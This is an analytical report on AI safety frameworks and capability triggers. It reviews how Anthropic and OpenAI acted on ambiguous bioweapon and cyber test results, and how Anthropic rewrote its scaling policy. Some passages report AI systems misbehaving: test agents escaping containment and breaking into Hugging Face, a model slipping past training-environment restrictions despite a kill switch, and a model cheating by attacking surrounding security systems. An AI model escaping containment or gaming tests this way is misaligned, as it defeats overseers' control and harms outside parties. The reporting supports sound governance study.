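| Decider | An outside firm | WHO's director-general, with expert advice | A rule agreed in advance | Usually the developer |
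| Cost of a false alarm | Investors lose money, and countries get aid they need less | Unused vaccine and lost trust | Poor households get money they can use anyway | From a few blocked requests to a long pause |
| How often the event recurs | Two qualifying outbreaks between 2006 and early 2020 | Four pandemics between 1918 and 2009 | A flood this large about every five years | No catastrophe yet, but new models every few months |

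A trigger needed more than a precise measurement to be useful. The World Bank's conditions were more exact than WHO's, yet they excluded an epidemic that most people would have wanted the insurance to cover. The flood trigger did better because a river level is both easy to measure and closely tied to the damage. Even so, a forecast at one station was an imperfect guide to flooding in particular villages, some of which flooded weeks after others. AI triggers, as described earlier, tend to be either easy to measure or closely tied to the harm, but not both.

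The first stage of the flood payments also took little effort. A forecast just above 50 percent would be wrong almost half the time, but a false alarm at that stage would have wasted only some telephone calls. Even a mistaken payment would have gone to people who were short of food. Extra monitoring of an AI model would similarly waste little if the alarm were false, while a long pause is more like the vaccine contracts, where a false alarm wastes much more.

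The evidence is mixed on who should decide whether a trigger has been met. The outside firm could ignore political pressure, but it had no power to pay for Ebola in the Congo however bad the epidemic became. WHO could use its judgement, and critics accused it of corruption. Madhav and colleagues warn that officials may become more or less willing to declare an emergency if the declaration releases money, especially to their own agency. An AI developer that judges its own tests has an incentive to find that the trigger has not been met, as the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic shows.

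Discretionary decisions can be quick. The Pandemic Fund (2026), which gives grants to poorer countries, announced on 29 May 2026 that its board had made up to $220.6 million available for a new Ebola outbreak. WHO had declared an emergency 12 days earlier. But the disease had already crossed borders by the time of the announcement, and a board can also vote no. A compromise for AI could follow the World Bank's two windows. A test result would set a minimum response that managers could not waive, and the board could still respond earlier or do more.

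### The missing record

The most obvious thing AI triggers lack is a long history of similar events. Hydrologists can estimate a river's one-in-five-year flow from decades of measurements, and 30 years of measurements would include about six floods that large. They can also compare each forecast with what the river did a few days later, and correct their forecasts if they are usually too high.

Pandemic insurers had far less data. According to *Consider inequality*, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions for a payout. Two events in 14 years are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one every two years to one every 60 years or so. The designers therefore relied on models. Artemis reported that the modelled chance of a payout was 4.92 percent for one class of bond and 9.44 percent for the other, but two outbreaks are hardly enough to check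 those figures. The WHO review similarly warned that although recent influenza pandemics had seemed to be getting milder, four observations were too few to support that conclusion.

No AI-assisted catastrophes have been observed. If capable models had been in wide use for three years without one, the true rate could still be as high as one a year, at the same level of confidence. Even that weak limit would apply only if the risk had stayed constant, and we could infer little from it about next year's more capable models.

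A longer record won't entirely solve this, because responding to a warning can make it harder to tell whether the warning was right. Sending cash to a village doesn't stop the river from rising, so forecasters still find out whether they were right. But if a developer restricts a model and no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Public health has a milder version of this problem. Vaccination and quarantine change the course of an epidemic, but epidemiologists can still count infections.

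Developers can, however, build a track record for the first half of the prediction, which infers a model's capabilities from its test results. Safeguards on a released model don't remove its underlying abilities, so researchers can re-examine it a year later with better tools and harder tests to see whether the original verdict was right. With new models every few months, they could check dozens of verdicts in the time it takes for a few large floods on the Jamuna. Developers would have to keep the old models and their original safety arguments, and publish the mistakes. Commitments must still rely on expert judgement for the second half, which predicts whether those capabilities will lead to actual harm. If that judgement is wrong, a trigger might work exactly as written and still miss the danger, as the World Bank's did in the Congo.

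## What AI companies did when test results were ambiguous

Anthropic and OpenAI have applied their triggers to several new models since May 2025. In three of the most important cases, the company acted before it could determine whether the model had the dangerous capability. Two of these models might have been able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the third was unusually good at hacking.

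### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In early 2025 it decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not reached this threshold, but that a model might soon do so. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company therefore began work on the safeguards before any model required them.

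When Claude Opus 4 was ready in May, people who used it in Anthropic's small trial had written better plans for acquiring a bioweapon, but every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model required ASL-3 protections, but activated them anyway as a "precautionary and provisional" action (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It concluded that Opus 4 needed nothing stricter than ASL-3, and released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 standard.

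Anthropic presented the decision as an optional precaution under its policy. But the policy used a rule-out standard, requiring the stricter safeguards for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the trigger. A company that doesn't know whether a model needs the safeguards can hardly have determined that, so on a plain reading Anthropic had no choice. This affects whether the decision shows that the commitment worked, because if the precaution had been voluntary, the people in charge would deserve more of the credit than the rule.

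Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and protected the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls aimed at sophisticated criminals and terrorists. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop jailbreaks that would work on many weapons questions, not to hide single facts that anyone could look up. The classifiers added what the company called moderate computing costs and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

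Anthropic said it might remove these protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not reached the trigger. Nine months later, it was still improving them and did not yet know whether the model had needed them.

### The laboratory trial and the zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic reported ambiguous results from a laboratory trial it had supported, but did not name the trial. It probably meant the one described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped to found, paid for part of that trial, and Anthropic employees helped design and run it.

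The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants could spend up to 156 hours in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

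Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 percent of those without. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without them reached the step. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled a novice's chances or reduced them by about a quarter.

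The trial was much larger than Anthropic's own but still too small. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Four successes in 77 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 13 percent, which includes the 10 percent in Karnofsky's example.

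A sceptic could fairly point out that the participants without models did just as well. Someone more worried could reply that Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months, and that 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Those who did were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials.

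Newer models had also come out by the time the results were published. Participants began with Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. They got GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Opus 4.1 four days before the end. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, they cited documents on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. They warned against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

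*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, found much larger benefits on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, and their average score on a test of practical virology knowledge from 5 to 28 percent. The two studies are compatible, because a person can know the right procedure and still be unable to carry it out. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

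The trial therefore left Anthropic in its "zone of ambiguity", which undermined one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important trigger, the company could use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. In February it conceded that this had mostly not happened, because it was too uncertain itself to make a strong case to outsiders.

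Under a rule-out standard, a company promises to add safeguards when it can't show that a model is safe. Acting this early leaves it with less evidence to show others, and that problem is hard to avoid. A rival or a government that has made no such promise can reply that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous.

The safeguards also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with the people it pays to chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. Better capability tests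 would not have revealed this failure, so a commitment also needs someone to check, after the company switches the safeguards on, that they cover everyone who can use the model.

### OpenAI prepares for High, then treats a model as High

OpenAI had a similar trigger for biology, a capability level it called High. On 18 June 2025, the company said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Its head of safety systems told Axios that he expected some successors to the o3 model to do so (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). OpenAI still rated o3 below High, but it was already running early versions of the new safeguards on o3 and other models.

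OpenAI's plan resembled Anthropic's. The company would train its models to give the public general biological explanations but withhold detailed laboratory help. It would also block suspicious answers automatically and have staff review some cases. To test these measures, it paired biologists with people skilled at breaking AI safeguards, because most of the biologists lacked that skill and most of their partners could not tell whether a model's answer was dangerous.

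ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, was the first model the company treated as High. It could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI activated the High safeguards as a precaution.

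ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, though even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40 percent. On questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored higher than any other OpenAI model tested but lower than the typical expert, who got 42 percent. SecureBio also gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

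Seven outside experts also each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that would not refuse their requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of its mistakes could set back even a partly experienced person by months.

None of this showed that the model had reached the trigger, which concerns novices. OpenAI based its decision on accumulated small improvements. Its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and it reasoned that several steps that each looked minor could together take a model past the threshold. This reasoning accounts for gradual gains, which triggers that compare each model only with the last one can miss. The next month, OpenAI treated its main GPT-5 reasoning model as High in the same way.

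Some news coverage left out OpenAI's doubts. Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification meant the model could meaningfully assist novices, which OpenAI said it had not established. A company that acts on a rule-out standard should probably publish separate statements of what it is doing and what it believes. Otherwise readers may mistake a precaution for a finding, and stop believing such announcements if no harm follows.

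### Astra and the Critical trigger

OpenAI's third decision involved a higher trigger and more expensive measures. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A model can meet the Critical trigger either through the condition on zero-day exploits or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

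OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as OpenAI's framework required.

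On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had earned a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Specialists also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

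This evidence was much more direct than anything the companies had on biological weapons, because a company can safely let a model break into the company's own copy of a browser, but nobody can safely let a novice finish making a pathogen. Outsiders can also check some of the results, since the people who maintain a program can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. OpenAI said it was reporting two flaws that Astra had found. The doubt about Astra lasted 25 days, while the doubt about Opus 4 lasted at least nine months, probably mainly because the evidence on Astra was more direct.

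OpenAI still had to interpret the vague wording of its trigger. It wrote that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". The second condition is easier to meet than the trigger's "without human intervention". The trigger also refers to "many" systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, so it either read "many" loosely or relied on unpublished results. Both choices were cautious because they made a Critical finding more likely.

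On the same day, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it released the model within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI also reported a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

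In August, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. By the time it did, it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough, so the framework's requirement to halt further development never applied. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

A critic could say that OpenAI controlled both verdicts and announced them in an order that suited it. OpenAI could reply that it used the uncertain period to build the safeguards, which is what a buffer is for. Both may be right. Outsiders could have judged this better if OpenAI had published in advance the tests that the safeguards had to pass.

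### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI paused other work in 2026 because of what its models had already done. In July, agents it was testing on hacking tasks escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. In September, a different model got around the restrictions on a training environment.

| What happened | What OpenAI did |
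|---|---|
| July: test agents broke into Hugging Face | Stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then allowed this again case by case; later paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August: OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls and monitored all use of Astra with tools |
| 20 September: a research model gained limited internet access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |

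The two-week pause is the hardest to classify. It applied to reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI meant to release, including Astra. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Fortune (2026) described the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. It also reported that OpenAI had told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in September OpenAI wrote that, after the incident, it had paused the training to harden its training infrastructure.

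The incident probably explains the new monitoring rules better than the trigger does. The rules covered all training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. A trigger that Astra alone might have reached would not account for such a broad change. The extra measures for Astra are easier to attribute to the trigger, because OpenAI dates them to its finding of 7 August.

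A containment failure, not a capability trigger, led to OpenAI's September pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model had found a gap in the network filters and that a kill switch failed. OpenAI then moved its most advanced training to environments with no internet connection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of isolated systems and new routes to the internet, which OpenAI worked to close before it resumed training.

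Under the company's later rules, work on a model in training now stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The company can automate this decision because it is much easier to establish whether a model has connected to the internet than whether it could exploit "many" critical systems. But the rule takes effect only after the first barrier has failed.

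### Earlier action and outside opinion

The table compares the three decisions that capability triggers set off.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's position when it acted | Had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 | Had no definitive evidence of High capability | Could not rule out Critical capability |
| Main response | Classifiers and stronger security | Blocking, monitoring and stronger security | Partial pause, delayed release and restricted access |
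| Later evidence | Still ambiguous in February 2026 | Still ambiguous in February 2026 | OpenAI judged the trigger met after 25 days |
| Head start over waiting for proof | At least nine months | At least seven months | 25 days |
| Effect on outsiders | Some rivals adopted similar classifiers, but no wider agreement on the risk | Little visible effect | Anthropic saw no need to pause |

In all three cases the company acted before it had proof, but the commitment fully explains this only if the company would otherwise have waited. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before choosing safeguards, so it might have added some of them without a formal trigger. In the Astra case, the Hugging Face incident had already led the company to tighten its controls. The evidence that the commitment made a difference is strongest for Opus 4, because Anthropic had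 built much of the system to meet the ASL-3 standard.

The companies also acted earliest when the safeguards were least burdensome. If mid-2025 models could not in fact coach a novice, the first two decisions were false alarms, but they mostly used computing power and staff time and blocked some questions. Pausing the training of a company's best models is a far greater burden, and OpenAI did that mainly after incidents. This is partly reasonable, since once a model has broken into another company's systems, there is no doubt that it can. It also means these cases give little evidence about whether a company would stop training for long because of a test result alone.

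The triggers persuaded few people outside the companies. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging other developers to adopt similar frameworks, and says some companies now use comparable classifiers against biological weapons. It also believes the policy helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. These effects came more from the existence of the policy than from the finding about Opus 4. OpenAI made its decision on ChatGPT agent two months after Anthropic's, but based it on its own tests.

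Astra provided better evidence, but Anthropic, OpenAI's nearest rival, still did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to its 186-page risk report. Anthropic's position is coherent, because OpenAI's finding concerned OpenAI's model, and a company with better safeguards might not need to stop. In September OpenAI was still calling for common standards on when development should slow or stop.

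Actual incidents seem to have got more attention from politicians. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news article dated 10 August on the congressman's website, describes concern over security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and says US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The Astra announcement was only three days old at the time, so it can't have been the main cause.

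Records of attempted misuse may also be more persuasive than test scores. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on how people had tried to misuse its models, including possible efforts to build biological weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. An attempt shows that someone wanted a weapon and thought a model might help, but it doesn't settle the question the laboratory trial left open, which is whether the model could have helped enough.

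### How Anthropic judges its triggers now

Anthropic now keeps its safeguards against ordinary biological and chemical weapons in place on its most capable models, so the hard decisions are now about higher triggers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates two of these triggers, one for automating AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. In the report, test scores are now evidence within a larger argument, and no single score decides the outcome. The section on misalignment, for example, argues from a series of numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, to an overall judgement of the risk.

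The trigger for novel weapons is met if a model could replace the very rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and use one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, released after the August report, could not. The group MCNAIR examined the public evidence for that conclusion and pointed out how much it depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. Outsiders can't easily repeat such evaluations, which need many experts. The most recent automated test MCNAIR could find was from May.

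Anthropic has let outsiders examine its private evidence on the AI research trigger. METR assessed the February 2026 risk report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had extensive access to internal data when it assessed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This time it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

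Anthropic and METR had much the same evidence and agreed about the danger, but could still disagree about whether the trigger had been met. Such a disagreement is less alarming over an early-warning threshold than over a main trigger. Even so, if METR was right, Anthropic had unknowingly used up some of its buffer.

Two weeks after METR published its review, Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish item citing the Financial Times. The news came on the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing and didn't reassure the company's critics or deter investors. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement about the company's risk-taking, released the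 day before the listing. Investors still put more than $81 billion into the offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

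## Keeping the commitment from being reinterpreted or rewritten

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its trigger for automated AI research, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Under the policy in force until February, that finding would probably have required the company to pause until it could protect its models from state-backed hackers. By November the policy required much less. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and redefined the trigger three times between February and July.

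A developer that writes its own commitment can always do something like this, by interpreting the wording in its own favor or by rewriting it. Sometimes it will be right to, because people who write rules for technology that doesn't exist yet make mistakes. But outsiders need some way to tell whether the developer is correcting a mistake or avoiding its commitment.

### How a costly response biases the verdict

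Under the cost rule described earlier, an expensive response should require stronger evidence. Expense also creates a separate problem by affecting how people interpret the evidence. In the earlier example, the model that passed both the quick tests and the harder one had an 85 percent chance of having the dangerous capability, and a pause was worthwhile above 60 percent.

Suppose the people writing the assessment have to judge whether the testers gave the model more help than an attacker would have, and whether the substitute task was easier than the real one. If each judgement lowers the estimate by a fifth, 85 percent becomes 54 percent and the company carries on. Nobody has lied, and either adjustment might be defensible on its own. If the response had been a cheap classifier, worthwhile above 4 percent, the same adjustments would not have changed the decision, and nobody would have had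 much reason to argue for them.

Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic, where he expected a pause to harm the company greatly with little discernible benefit to the public. He does not think the pressure led to any unreasonable decisions.

Few people admit to such pressure at their own employer, so his account deserves some weight. But he was also defending a rewrite he had led, and the pressure was one of his main reasons for it. His assurance about the judgment calls is weaker than it sounds, because several reasonable calls can produce a wrong verdict if they all favor the same conclusion.

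A company can also make a commitment easier to meet by changing what it requires. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security half of its ASL-3 standard, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. It argued that a terrorist was more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the risk. The argument is sensible, but the company would have had a motive to narrow the standard even if doing so had been a bad idea.

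### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the two texts for GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. The main changes were these:

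| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause development and release whenever safeguards fell short | A promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Protection of weights from state-backed hackers | A requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
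| Triggers for AI research | Two: doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | One: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year |
| Public documents | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Roadmap of non-binding goals |

The change to the research triggers is easy to overlook. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under the new policy, such a model creates no obligation unless it also speeds up progress enough to meet the higher trigger. Anthropic also removed a reference to cyber operations, dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and added sabotage by its own models. Williams and Freund found no explanation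 for the removals.

The promise to delay still applies in two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that meets the research trigger, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it is safe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies, since companies keep their unreleased models secret. Without that evidence about its competitors, Anthropic has no duty to delay.

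Anthropic has since made four smaller revisions, none of which restored the general promise.

- Version 3.1, in April, changed the definition of the research trigger and stated that the company might pause in other situations too.
- Version 3.2, later that month, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board. The trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers.
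- Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the trigger for novel biological and chemical weapons.
- Version 3.4, in July, redefined the research trigger again. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report, but reduced the number of staff entitled to see the full version. It appears to have still been the latest version in early December.

### A trigger that kept moving

Anthropic now meets the research trigger if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically and automation is a likely reason. For the speed-up to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms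 normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubled progress would make it 81 times as effective.

Under the July revision, the trigger is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of three a year without AI tools, and the tools brought it back up to nine, its earlier rate. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic does not count this case because it wants the trigger to mark the point at which AI research starts to accelerate itself, and a steady rate might not lead to acceleration. It admits that the trigger "has proven difficult to operationalize".

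That is a respectable reason, but the timing was awkward. The revision took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's August Risk Report covered models the company had a week later, on 15 July. METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it is hard to tell from the change log alone whether Anthropic would have reached a different verdict under the April wording.

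In November, however, Anthropic applied the words "or expect" even though doing so was inconvenient for the company. According to Zinner, it based its finding on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that this model did not meet the trigger, though it called the assessment uncertain. A company trying to avoid its commitment could have waited for a model that clearly met the trigger.

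The finding still left a gap in the requirement for outside review. Anthropic must commission a review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company has concluded crosses the research trigger. This duty may not yet apply if the company has met the trigger but none of its models has. Anthropic has let METR review parts of its reports anyway, but a less willing company could use the distinction to avoid a review for months.

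### The case for the rewrite

Karnofsky's main argument is that a company achieves little by pausing alone. Some rivals are not far behind, and he thinks they would treat a pause as an opportunity. A company in the zone of ambiguity also cannot prove that the danger is high, so others would probably think it was raising a false alarm. He adds that the leading company is best placed to propose that everyone slow down. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in some future situation, but he objects to promising one in advance because its value would depend on the politics of the moment and on who found the evidence convincing. He doubts that anyone can write those conditions down.

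The argument about honesty is stronger. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used an exemption for cases where rivals were less careful, or dropped it openly. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think the exemption would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Their first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative", because they thought it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They warmed to it partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and partly because the Risk Reports cover models used only inside the company.

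The November finding is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that heavy consequences discourage candour, since Anthropic made a positive finding once doing so no longer meant a pause. But Anthropic may have had other reasons. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves important facts out of its prospectus, and some investors may have been pleased to hear that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A candid finding is also less useful if it has almost no consequences.

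On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The policy had not clearly promised such a pause, and defenders of the rewrite can fairly point out that the company held back without a rule forcing it to. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would pause or slow development by a significant amount because of a policy like this, and a pause in releases does not contradict him. It does cast some doubt on the idea that a company gains nothing by holding back alone. But the pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it likes without breaking its word.

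### The case against it

In online discussion of the change, critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Others said people had made career decisions relying on the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that he had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

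The documents partly support each side. Anyone who read the opening of version 2.2 would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had promised to pause, but the footnotes contained an exemption, and the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Similarly, the definition of an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's own 2024 primer includes an unqualified promise to delay, but a later passage recommends an exemption in case less careful rivals get close to building more capable models.

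A more fundamental criticism was that if Anthropic's leaders can remove a promise to pause whenever they think pausing is unwise, then pausing always depended on whether they wanted to, and the tests and thresholds only informed that decision. Karnofsky answers that the company could not change the policy at will, since he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year. This is a fair point about haste, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that sees a trigger coming two years away has plenty of time for a slow revision. The delay also had a drawback, because Anthropic issued version 2.2, with the promise in its first sentence, while staff were debating whether to drop that promise.

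Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, could cite the rewrite as a reason to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. That fear was reasonable in March, but it is hard to show that it has come true. OpenAI announced its own rewrite in August and gave quite different reasons.

Their complaint about self-grading is easier to check. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* covers the goal, mentioned earlier, of outdoing the company's bug bounty programme at finding flaws. Anthropic set that goal in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and declared it complete on 6 October after comparing an automated system with its bounties from April to September. Anyone can check whether Anthropic changed the goal, because the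 original wording is still online, but the company built the system, designed the comparison and judged the result itself.

### How the exemptions grew

METR's original 2023 proposal allowed an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its commitment if rivals go ahead without similar safeguards. Later versions made such clauses easier to use.

| Text | The developer may relax its safeguards if |
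|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | The risk from other developers is unacceptably high, and it has tried everything else, including pressing for regulation |
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | There is an "extreme emergency", for example because a reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic's second version, 2024 | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's triggers, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
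| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's third version, 2026 | No exemption is needed, because the strictest safeguards apply only if competitors match them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

The 2023 wording of the exemption described an event that might never happen. By 2024 Anthropic needed only a careless competitor that was nearly as advanced, which is normal in a competitive industry. In 2026 it reversed the default. It had previously started with strict safeguards and had to justify lowering them, but now it starts with weaker ones and adds to them under certain conditions. The company wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had any occasion to use the exemption.

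METR's version of the clause required a developer using it to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe. Many people hoped that such an announcement would alarm the public into acting. Karnofsky came to expect instead that nobody would do anything, and that other companies would learn to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

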